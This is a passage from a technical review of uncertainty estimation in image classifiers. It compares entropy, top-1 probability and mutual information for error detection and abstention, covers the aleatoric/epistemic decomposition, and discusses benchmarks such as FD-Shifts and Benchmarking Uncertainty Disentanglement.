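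Entropy can flag errors better than top-1 probability if the network's error rate depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose 200 images all have a top-1 probability of 0.6. For half of them, one rival class has the other 0.4, and the network is right 70% of the time. For the rest, four rivals have 0.1 each, and it is right 50% of the time. Top-1 probability gives all 200 images the same score. Entropy is 0.67 for the first half and 1.23 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second half as riskier. The network is right on 60% of the 200 images overall, so its top-1 probability is perfectly calibrated by the usual test. Good calibration therefore doesn't ensure that top-1 probability is the best score for flagging errors.

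Top-1 probability beats every other score based on the same list of probabilities if a stricter condition holds, namely that among images given the same list, the top class is right as often as its listed probability implies. Whether entropy improves on top-1 probability therefore depends on whether images whose remaining probability is spread over many classes are wrong more often than their top-1 probabilities imply. If they are wrong less often, entropy does even worse than Chow's rule predicts. Decision theory doesn't determine which happens in a trained network.

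Wrong probabilities also make entropy a worse estimate of expected logarithmic loss. By Soen's formula, this loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the divergence between the true and predicted ones. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 when the true probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. Its expected loss is 1.39 nats, of which 0.61 comes from real ambiguity and 0.78 from the network's error. The entropy of its prediction is only 0.06 nats.

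### Temperature can change the order

Temperature scaling keeps each image's predicted class but can change the order of the images. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Rabanser and Papernot write the top-1 probability in a form that shows where the reordering comes from:

$$p_{\max}(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j \exp(-d_j/T)},$$

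where $d_j$ is the gap between the largest logit and that of another class $j$. With two classes, there is only one gap, and the image with the larger gap has the higher top-1 probability at every temperature. With more classes, an image with one close rival can change places with an image that has several distant ones.

Suppose image X has logits 1 and 0, with all other classes negligible, and image Y has logits 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

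| Temperature | Top-1, X | Top-1, Y | Entropy, X | Entropy, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Both scores rank Y as less certain at temperature 1 and X as less certain at temperature 0.5. The top-1 probabilities cross at $T = 1/\ln 4$, about 0.72, where both equal 0.80, and the entropies cross at about 0.52. Between those two temperatures, the two scores rank X and Y in opposite orders. A comparison of entropy with top-1 probability at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

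At a low temperature, an image's certainty depends mostly on the closest rival to its top class, while a high temperature gives more weight to the number of rivals. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows both effects with three images and four classes. One image, with a probability of 0.40 for its top class and 0.20 for each of the others, is the most certain at temperature 0.3, the second most certain at 1 and the least certain at 3. The reordering also affects methods that return a list of every class above a common threshold. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) explains that temperature scaling allows some combinations of lists that no threshold could produce before, and finds that the lists become shorter.

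Two images swap places if their crossing point lies anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, as 0.72 lies between 1 and 0.5. Swaps therefore needn't be rare, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that they are because two images have equal top-1 probabilities only at isolated temperatures. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the quality of abstention almost unchanged, and they cite two other studies that found small improvements.

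Chow's rule also limits what temperature can achieve. If the probabilities are already correct at temperature 1, reordering the images by changing the temperature can't improve error detection. If the probabilities are wrong, a better temperature may make them more accurate, but a single temperature for all images can't correct a network that is overconfident about dogs and well calibrated on cats.

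## Experiments that check the two parts against known or human-labelled uncertainty

Wimmer and colleagues tried the entropy decomposition with two methods on small images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, with nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They checked whether any method gives a pair of estimates in which one follows only aleatoric uncertainty and the other only epistemic uncertainty, a property called disentanglement.

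### Nineteen methods and human votes

No dataset records the true uncertainty of a photograph, so every test needs a substitute. For aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy of labels chosen by different people. The labels came from ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H, which add labels from several annotators to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images, about fifty per image in CIFAR-10H. The entropy is zero if all 50 people choose "cat", and 0.50 nats if 40 choose "cat" and 10 choose "dog".

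To test the epistemic part, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with artificially corrupted ones and used AUROC to measure how often a corrupted image scored higher than an ordinary one. The corruption looked mild, at the second of five levels, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27%.

Twelve of the nineteen methods produce a second-order distribution (a distribution over lists of class probabilities), so they give both expected entropy and mutual information. They include Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, Kendall and Gal's classifier with noisy logits, and two of its successors by Collier and colleagues. The twelve also include two evidential methods, which train one network to output the second-order distribution directly. The other seven methods give a single score per image. All the ImageNet networks started from a pretrained ResNet-50, and the plain classifier reached 78.5% accuracy.

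The two estimates, expected entropy and mutual information, ranked images in nearly the same order. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A second decomposition formula gave similar results, and deliberately adding epistemic uncertainty to the data hardly lowered the correlations.

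The two estimates would be somewhat correlated even if both were perfect, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a network therefore has less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, the highest rank correlation they found between the annotators' entropy and a model's epistemic estimate from the second formula. They attribute the rest of the correlation to the decomposition formulas.

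That limit is probably too low, because annotators' votes are a noisy measure of an image's true ambiguity, and the noise weakens any correlation with the votes. Suppose the votes correlate at 0.5 with true ambiguity. An epistemic uncertainty that correlates at 0.9 with true ambiguity would then correlate at only about 0.45 with the votes. The benchmark's results suggest that the effect is about this large. Nearly all the methods' scores, including those meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, correlated with annotator entropy at only 0.37 to 0.46. An epistemic estimate that reaches 0.45 would match the votes about as well as anything in the benchmark.

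### Corrupted images and a feature-distance score

The results on corrupted images also count against the formula, which implies that mutual information should be used to detect them. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of turning each second-order distribution into a score, and the score that best detected corrupted images often did not measure disagreement. The shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers, did best of the twelve methods at this task. Its advantage over the plain classifier disappeared when they replaced its best score with the formula's estimate.

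The highest AUROC came from the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't use class probabilities. It measures how far a new image's features lie from the class centres, using a Gaussian distribution fitted to the network's features for each class of training image. The score had almost no correlation with annotator entropy, and its rank correlation with an ordinary classifier's score was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore recommend combining two specialised scores instead of splitting one score into two parts.

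The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it so far. A low correlation is easy to achieve, since a random number would have a correlation of zero with any score, so the Mahalanobis score is useful only if it detects unfamiliar images. It was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same type and strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the third level of corruption. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, another method that measures how unusual an image's features are, did worst of all on this task, with an AUROC of 0.675.

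### Errors, abstention and calibration

The choice among these methods hardly mattered for detecting errors. On ImageNet, most had an AUROC within 0.014 of the plain classifier's, and the newest did no better than dropout or deep ensembles. The two evidential methods had clearly higher AUROCs, but their classifiers were less accurate. Jaeger and colleagues warned about this problem, where a method gains AUROC by making errors that are easy to spot. At similar accuracy, the evidential methods lost their advantage.

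The results for abstention were similar. Mucsányi and colleagues averaged the accuracy on accepted images over all coverage levels, and every method except the Mahalanobis score reached more than 0.91. Only a few beat the plain classifier. Because of its specialisation, the Mahalanobis score can't separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. Other methods again did better on calibration. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation detected errors no better than the plain classifier, but their probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies.

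The error scores also held up on ImageNet as image corruption increased. By the fifth level, accuracy had fallen below 25%, while the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and AUROC fell. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. Much of the evidence about disentanglement comes from CIFAR-10 and similar small images, which is a reason for caution about the experiments below.

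### Whether votes measure noise in the image

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) does not use annotator votes as ground truth. Its example is a set of face photographs, each labelled for emotion by ten people. The ten may disagree because the expression is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty, but they may also disagree because they miss subtle features that a more skilled observer would find. Similarly, people who don't know birds may disagree about whether a sharp photograph shows a partridge or a ruffed grouse.

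The software library and benchmark *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position and uses annotators' vote shares as a reasonable proxy for the true class probabilities. It treats the annotators as part of the process that generates the data, so it counts whatever makes them disagree as noise for the learner and leaves their own uncertainty aside.

Which position is right depends on where the training labels come from. If the same kind of people labelled the training images in the same way, a network can't predict their labels better than the vote shares allow, so their confusion is irreducible for the network. If the labels come from another source, such as a biopsy, the votes overstate the noise. CIFAR-10H lies between these cases. It has fifty votes for each of the 10,000 test images, but the networks learn from the single labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training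 images, and those labels may not contain the same confusions.

Even fifty votes measure an image's label entropy only coarsely. Suppose 2% of all possible annotators would call an image a dog and the rest would call it a cat. The true entropy is 0.098 nats, but there is a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) that none of fifty annotators says "dog", which would make the recorded entropy zero. The votes can identify very confusing images, but they can't reliably rank the many images that are nearly clear.

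### The defence from correlated truths

De Jong and colleagues also object to using the correlation between the two estimates as a test. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, and suppose the estimates are ideal except for independent errors:

$$u_a = \alpha U_a + \varepsilon_a, \qquad u_e = \beta U_e + \varepsilon_e, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(u_a, u_e) = \alpha\beta \operatorname{Cov}(U_a, U_e).$$

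When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates must correlate if the true values do. The estimates also correlate highly when a method returns total uncertainty for both. The correlation therefore can't distinguish a method that separates the two perfectly from one that doesn't separate them at all.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish how much correlation is acceptable. Independent errors can only weaken the correlation, so under the same assumptions the estimates correlate no more strongly than the true uncertainties. A correlation of 0.78 would be acceptable only if the true uncertainties correlate at 0.78 or more, so defending the estimates requires measuring that true correlation.

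*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) treats the annotators' vote shares as the true class probabilities. It defines epistemic uncertainty as regret, the expected loss of the network's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret have a correlation of 0.87.

Overconfidence probably explains much of this. The overconfident network in the previous section, which gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 when the true ones were 0.70 and 0.30, has a regret of 0.78 nats under logarithmic loss. If every annotator had chosen the first class, its regret would be only 0.01 nats. So if a network is confident about nearly everything, its regret is highest on the images that annotators disagree on.

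On CIFAR-10, most of the correlation of 0.93 or more that Mucsányi and colleagues found could therefore come from the images themselves. The comparison is loose, because regret also includes mistakes that all the models share, which mutual information can't capture. The CIFAR-10 figure also doesn't carry over to other data. When Paplhám and colleagues repeated the calculation on eight image collections with several labels per image, including microscope images, plankton and tree species, the true parts correlated at no more than 0.62. For ImageNet, the best available figure is the doubtful 0.45.

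### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues change one kind of uncertainty on purpose, so they don't need a true value for each image. They require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and not to change with the other kind when the two are unrelated, which they call orthogonality. Tests of consistency alone are too easy, because total uncertainty rises with either kind and so passes the tests for both.

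To change epistemic uncertainty, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the training images. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of them. In each experiment, the drop in accuracy stood in for the true change. Ideally, the epistemic estimate has a correlation of 1 with the error rate in the first experiment and 0 in the second, and the aleatoric estimate has the reverse. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) is the average distance from this ideal:

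$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a, U_a) - 1| + |\rho(u_e, U_e) - 1| + |\rho(u_a, U_e)| + |\rho(u_e, U_a)|\Big).$$

Here $U_a$ is the error rate when the labels change and $U_e$ is the error rate when the amount of data changes. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. If total uncertainty were used for both estimates and tracked the error rate perfectly, it would score 0.5, because it would satisfy both consistency terms and fail both orthogonality terms.

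Methods derived from Kendall and Gal's did badly by this measure. De Jong and colleagues tested a version that calculates one entropy from the predicted noise on the logits and another from the variation of the logits across models. They combined it with four ways of sampling models and used CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. Its average UDE ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, no better than using total uncertainty for both estimates. Both estimates rose when the labels got noisier. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori had already reported in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) that learning one kind of uncertainty interferes with the other.

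The entropy decomposition had a lower average UDE, between 0.36 and 0.46. It was consistent almost everywhere and mainly failed on orthogonality. The table shows the two reference cases at the top, followed by the decomposition's results in three later experiments, with correlations given as absolute values.

| Case | Expected entropy with label noise (ideal 1) | Mutual information with data size (ideal 1) | Expected entropy with data size (ideal 0) | Mutual information with label noise (ideal 0) | UDE |
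|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect split | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total used twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.98 | 0.73 | over 0.9 | over 0.9 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The ImageNet row comes from an ensemble of three networks. Its mutual information, the epistemic estimate, changed with the size of the training set but not with label noise, almost as the theory requires. Only the aleatoric estimate, expected entropy, failed, because it changed with the size of the training set as well as with label noise. De Jong and colleagues say this result qualifies the conclusion of Mucsányi and colleagues that no method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

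De Jong and colleagues, like Wimmer and colleagues, found that expected entropy fails as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but on CIFAR-10 it changed in the opposite direction. Wimmer and colleagues saw the estimate fall as the training set grew, whereas de Jong and colleagues saw it rise in networks trained from scratch. Training length is a likely reason. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs (passes through the data) when there were fewer images, so a network given 1% of the images saw each one a hundred times as often. This much repetition tends to make networks confident about everything, which lowers expected entropy. If so, whether more data seems to add or remove noise can depend on training length, which has nothing to do with the images.

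The dropout rate also matters. On CIFAR-10, the UDE was lowest when dropout disabled 60% of the network's units at random, and raising the rate to 50% barely reduced accuracy. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that Flipout, which adds random noise to a network's weights, gave an epistemic uncertainty of zero, but it had the best average UDE in the tests by de Jong and colleagues.

### How much the controlled tests establish

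Shuffling labels looks like a dubious way to change only aleatoric uncertainty, since noisy labels also make a problem harder to learn. In the simplest case, though, the method is sound. Suppose a learner estimates the probability $p$ of a class from $n$ labels. The variance of its estimate is $p(1-p)/n$. Putting this into the approximation for mutual information by Jain and Bates gives

$$\frac{p(1-p)/n}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

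The label noise cancels out of the mutual information, which with 100 labels is about 0.005 nats whether the class has a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. A deep network is very different from this case, and shuffling all the labels leaves nothing to learn. But noisy labels alone need not raise mutual information, so it is fair to count it as a fault when they do.

The UDE is weaker as a measure of size, because a correlation reflects the pattern of changes but not how large they are. An aleatoric estimate that changes by a thousandth of a nat has the same correlation with accuracy as one that doubles, if both move in perfect step with accuracy. The correlation can also be zero when the change is large. If mutual information goes from 1 to 2, stays at 2 and returns to 1 while accuracy drops in equal steps, the correlation is exactly zero. This matters for the ImageNet result, because each of its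 correlations uses four settings and a single run, to save computing time.

De Jong and colleagues emphasise another limitation of their experiment, that it compares averages over a whole test set. Their shuffling makes every image's label equally unreliable, so an estimate could respond perfectly to it and still fail to do what a user would want, which is to pick out the one smudged digit among a thousand clear ones.

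### Pretrained networks

Most practical classifiers start from a pretrained network, and the split seems to work worse for them. For the pretrained row in the table, de Jong and colleagues adapted three copies of an ImageNet-trained network to CIFAR-10. Mutual information was very small throughout and followed label noise almost perfectly. The resulting score was slightly worse than the idealised score for using total uncertainty as both measures.

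The cause may be that the three copies started from identical weights, rather than pretraining itself. Jain and Bates found that most of the disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from random starting weights and the order of the examples, and copies of one network lose much of the variation in starting weights. Testing an ensemble of separately pretrained networks would show whether pretraining is the cause.

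In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (February 2026), Toure and Stephens independently reached the same conclusion. They randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels and measured the percentage change in the epistemic estimate for each 1% rise in the aleatoric estimate. This ratio is ideally zero and, unlike the UDE, depends on the size of the changes.

| CIFAR-10 labels replaced | Mutual information, trained from scratch | Mutual information, frozen pretrained network |
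|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

In the second column, the whole network was Bayesian, with a distribution over all its weights. In the third, only the final layers were Bayesian, on top of a pretrained network with fixed weights. The architecture also differed, since the fully Bayesian network was small, with three convolutional layers, and the other was a much larger ResNet. The contrast therefore comes close to isolating the training regime as the cause but does not fully isolate it, although Toure and Stephens say that it does.

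They also suggest that the strong correlations in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues reflect pretraining as much as the formula. That may hold for ImageNet, but according to de Jong and colleagues, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and there the correlations were mostly higher. The two results are compatible because mutual information can stay flat on average when labels get noisier and still rank the images in nearly the same order as expected entropy.

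### Epistemic uncertainty class by class

The main purpose of Toure and Stephens's paper is to show which classes a model is unsure about. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ across the sampled models and $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance, then

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \sum_k C_k, \qquad C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

With two classes, this sum equals Jain and Bates's approximation because both classes have the same variance. Dividing by $\mu_k$ keeps $C_k$ from being small just because a class is rare. A class with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above about 0.01, however much the models disagree about it, but its $C_k$ can reach nearly 0.5.

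In the label-noise experiment on networks trained from scratch, the sum of the $C_k$ was less sensitive to noise than mutual information in nine of ten conditions, though both were close to ideal. With the frozen network, the sum was slightly worse than mutual information. On 100 classes, it exceeded mutual information by 17% for one type of Bayesian network and by 89% for dropout, because dividing by many small averages inflates it.

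Toure and Stephens also tested the score on retina photographs with four grades of disease, two of them severe enough to need treatment. They ranked images for referral to a doctor and measured the rate of severe cases that were not referred and that the network classified as mild, averaged over all referral thresholds. Ranking by the larger $C_k$ of the two severe grades gave a rate of 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information, 0.604 for entropy and 0.639 for top-1 probability. With dropout in place of the original Bayesian network, the advantage over mutual information almost disappeared (0.419 against 0.425).

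The new score has an advantage in this comparison because it accounts for which grades matter, while entropy and top-1 probability treat all grades alike. When some mistakes are worse than others, decision theory recommends comparing answers by their expected loss, which here depends on the total probability of the two severe grades. Toure and Stephens did not include this simple total among the ten scores they compared.

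### Invented targets with a computable answer

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, built data for which they can calculate the correct uncertainty. Their 13 datasets are tables of measurements, such as the chemistry of wines, rather than images, and the task is to predict a number. They kept the real inputs but generated the targets by drawing a function at random from a known family and adding noise of known size. They can then compute which functions remain plausible given a training sample.

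This allows a definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes both missing data and a badly fitted model. If $f$ ranges over the plausible functions, $\bar f$ is their average and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction, then under squared error

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(x) - \hat y)^2\big]}_{\text{posterior excess risk}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_f\big[f(x)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - \hat y\big)^2}_{\text{the model's own gap}}.$$

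Suppose the data leave two equally plausible values at some point, 3 and 5, and the model predicts 6. The posterior variance is 1 and the squared gap between the posterior mean and the prediction is $(4-6)^2 = 4$, so the excess risk is 5. If the true value is 5, the model's actual excess error is only 1. A model that predicted 5 would have an actual excess error of zero, but only by luck, because the data don't favour 5 over 3.

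Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks. The methods' aleatoric estimates had average rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the known noise. Their epistemic estimates did worse, at 0.16 to 0.69. For every method, the epistemic estimate agreed better with posterior variance than with posterior excess risk, and it agreed only weakly with the actual excess error. One would expect this, because the epistemic estimates measure disagreement among the sampled models and miss any excess error that all of them share.

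The benchmark also bears on the dispute about correlation. True posterior variance and true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for deep ensembles, slightly lower than the true value, and 0.50 for dropout, slightly higher. When compared with actual excess error instead of posterior variance, however, the ensemble's estimates were too strongly correlated by 0.22. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, measured against posterior variance, the entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. They add that low excess correlation doesn't make an estimate accurate, since the methods that did best on one measure weren't the best on the other.

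These figures don't establish what happens in image classifiers, because the inputs are short lists of numbers, the loss is squared error and the experimenters chose the noise. Actual excess error and noise were only weakly related here, whereas the corresponding quantities on CIFAR-10H had a correlation of 0.87. The natural correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty seems to depend on the data, the model and the loss, so there is no single figure to subtract.

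### Substitute tasks

The computable answers do help to judge the tests that other researchers use instead. In one experiment, models trained on white wines had to recognise red ones by their epistemic estimates. Red wines lie far from white ones in the data, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order as they did on true epistemic uncertainty. When Wizgall and colleagues compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed, and deep ensembles came first although they were not the most accurate methods. Success at finding one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty. This also weakens the corrupted-image test, and de Jong and colleagues add that a network may have learned from its training data that blurred or compressed images are ambiguous.

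Paplhám and colleagues found the same mismatch on images. They ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified the CIFAR-10H images with the most regret, then again by how well those estimates detected images from other datasets. The two rankings correlated at only 0.18 for similar datasets and 0.04 for very different ones. Two runs of the regret ranking correlated at 0.93, so chance does not explain the low correlations.

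Active learning is no better as a substitute for these checks. When Paplhám and colleagues chose which images to label for training by true regret, the value a perfect estimator would report, they mostly did about as well as random choice or worse on their microscope, plankton and tree images. Choosing by entropy generally worked better. An image with high regret may be so unusual that labelling it improves few other predictions.

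On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked almost the same for abstention as for regret, with a correlation of 0.96. Regret made up 69% of the networks' expected loss there, and ranking the images by regret gave nearly the same order as ranking them by total expected loss, so a score that was good for one purpose had to be good for the other. Such a dataset can't be used to test whether it helps to have two estimates.

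Paplhám and colleagues found two datasets where combining the two estimates could help, because total loss and regret ordered the images differently. They proved that a user who wants to limit both total loss and regret should rank images by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. In their experiments, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically reduced the distance from the optimum by 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, compared with the method's best single estimate. They chose the weights on the test images, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be even smaller.

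## Benchmarks of top-1 probability and entropy for catching errors

Most studies of error detection use top-1 probability as the baseline, a convention that goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. They trained a small three-layer network on MNIST and a larger residual network on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then measured how well top-1 probability separated wrong answers from right ones. The fifth column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with the value for a random score in brackets.

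| Dataset | Classes | Error rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Mean top-1 probability of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 (0.017) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 (0.05) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 (0.21) | 66% |

The CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average top-1 probability of 80%, so top-1 probability is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. It still separates wrong answers from right ones well because right answers tend to have even higher values. The precision-recall column shows that when errors are rare, precision can be low even if AUROC is high. On MNIST, the AUROC was 0.97, but only about half of the flagged predictions were errors, averaged over recall levels.

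Entropy appears only in a footnote. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the class probabilities from an even split, which is entropy in reverse:

$$\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \ln K - H(p).$$

It therefore ranks images exactly as entropy does. They report that its results were highly correlated with those of top-1 probability, but give no figures. Even if the correlation across tasks is high, one score could still beat the other by a point or two on every task.

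They also used top-1 probability to separate ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.95 on photographs of scenes and 0.97 on random noise. For the CIFAR-100 network, it was 0.91 and 0.88. The MNIST network had an AUROC of 0.96 on handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 0.85 on printed letters, to which it gave an average top-1 probability of 92%.

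### Ten classes, one ranking

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared the two scores on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.9233 and top-1 probability 0.9230. Of the about 6.6 million possible pairs of one error and one correct answer, entropy ranked the error as more uncertain in about 2,200 more pairs than top-1 probability did. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC, from resampling the test images, is −0.00002 to 0.00067, which includes zero. The rank correlation between the scores rounds to 1.000.

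The choice between entropy and top-1 probability would make little difference to a user. If the network classifies only the 9,000 images it is most certain about, it makes 281 errors when certainty is measured by entropy and 283 when it is measured by top-1 probability. If it classifies only 5,000, it makes 8 errors with either measure. Gogulapati also used 1,000 labelled images to set thresholds that keep the error rate below 5% with high confidence. The network could then classify 84.82% of the test images with entropy and 84.80% with top-1 probability.

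The experiment covers only one training run, so entropy's tiny lead might not recur. But the near-identical rankings fit the limits on entropy, which leave the two scores little room to differ when there are ten classes. Gogulapati also measured how far each image's internal features lay from the average for its predicted class. Combining that distance with the two scores worsened the ranking, lowering the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

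### The same predictions, different scores

Many comparisons change the classifier along with the score. For example, an ensemble makes fewer mistakes than one network, so its lower risk after abstention may be unrelated to its uncertainty estimate. Cattelan and Silva, in *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, avoided this problem by fixing each model's predictions and changing only the score that ranks them.

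They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each as a single network, as a deep ensemble of four, and as a network with ten Monte Carlo dropout passes. For single networks, top-1 probability and entropy gave similar risk-coverage curves, with a slight advantage for top-1 probability. They plotted the curves but gave no number for the difference.

For the ensembles and dropout models, they also tried mutual information and two measures of how much the class probabilities vary between predictions. On CIFAR-10, all the scores did about equally well with the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the top-1 probability of the averaged prediction did best. The individual predictions therefore added little beyond their average for ranking errors. This suggests that an ensemble catches mistakes better mainly because its averaged probabilities are better.

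### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, called FD-Shifts. They tested scores from separate research communities on six image collections, including wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON-17), street numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs grouped into broader categories (BREEDS). They used a convolutional network (CNN) and a newer architecture, a vision transformer (ViT) already trained on ImageNet.

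The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on ordinary test images. Lower is better. Each cell lists top-1 probability first and entropy second. The dropout columns average 50 passes.

| Dataset | CNN | CNN with dropout | ViT | ViT with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 / 62.7 | 52.6 / 53.5 | 86.1 / 85.8 | 113 / 112 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 / 8.21 | 7.79 / 7.89 | 1.89 / 1.89 | 1.54 / 1.55 |
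| CAMELYON-17 | 10.1 / 10.1 | 6.93 / 6.93 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 / 77.0 | 67.0 / 72.4 | 14.2 / 14.2 | 13.7 / 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 / 5.59 | 5.23 / 5.43 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| SVHN | 4.85 / 4.85 | 4.75 / 4.82 | 4.02 / 4.02 | 3.70 / 3.69 |

CAMELYON-17 has only two classes, so entropy and top-1 probability must perform equally on it. On the other datasets, their results differ by less than 4%, except for the CNN on CIFAR-100, where entropy is 10% worse without dropout and 8% worse with it.

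The 10% gap is doubtful. In a separate table on numerical precision, Jaeger and colleagues give top-1 probability an AURC of 77.4 for the CNN on CIFAR-100, not 70.2. The two tables also differ for the CNN on iWildCam and BREEDS, so they seem to come from partly different trained networks. If entropy's 77.0 came from the same networks as the 77.4, the two scores are about equal on CIFAR-100 too. The ViT, which misclassified far fewer CIFAR-100 images, had no gap.

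Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the top-1 baseline across a realistic range of failures. ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, did much worse on iWildCam, with an AURC of 143, more than twice that of top-1 probability. Entropy and top-1 probability performed so similarly in nearly every test that the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either one.

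The same was true when the test images differed from the training images. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the ViT's AURC was 69.0 with top-1 probability and 68.6 with entropy. On images from classes missing from training, entropy usually did better, but by about 1% or less. Mutual information should be most useful on such images, but with the CNN it mostly did worse than expected entropy. On new animal classes in iWildCam, the AURC was 218 with mutual information and 175 with expected entropy. Jaeger and colleagues found no clear sign that the two measures captured different kinds of uncertainty.

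FD-Shifts also showed that numerical precision can change the results. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round a value as close to 1 as 0.999999999 to exactly 1, so very confident predictions tie. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of top-1 probability was 0.859 with 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 with 64-bit. Entropy should suffer less because 32-bit numbers can still accurately store the tiny probabilities of the other classes, such as 0.000000001. A 32-bit comparison could therefore favour entropy because of rounding, which Jaeger and colleagues avoided by using 64 bits.

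### A disputed way of counting errors

FD-Shifts relies on AURC, which gives heavy weight to errors among the most confident predictions. In a list of 10,000 images ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place has a weight of 9.8, an error in 100th place 4.6, and an error in last place almost nothing. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the result, and some of these may be due to wrong labels.

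In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed an alternative called AUGRC, which Rabanser and Papernot describe as a way to reduce this bias towards low coverage. It multiplies the selective risk by the coverage before averaging, so the value at each cut-off is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of images, not just the accepted ones. An error's weight then falls linearly from the top of the list to the bottom, so errors in 1st and 100th place count almost equally.

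The first section's example of six images, with errors in third and sixth place, has an AUGRC of 0.139. Moving the errors to fourth and fifth place lowers AURC from 0.186 to 0.164 but leaves AUGRC unchanged and AUROC at 0.75.

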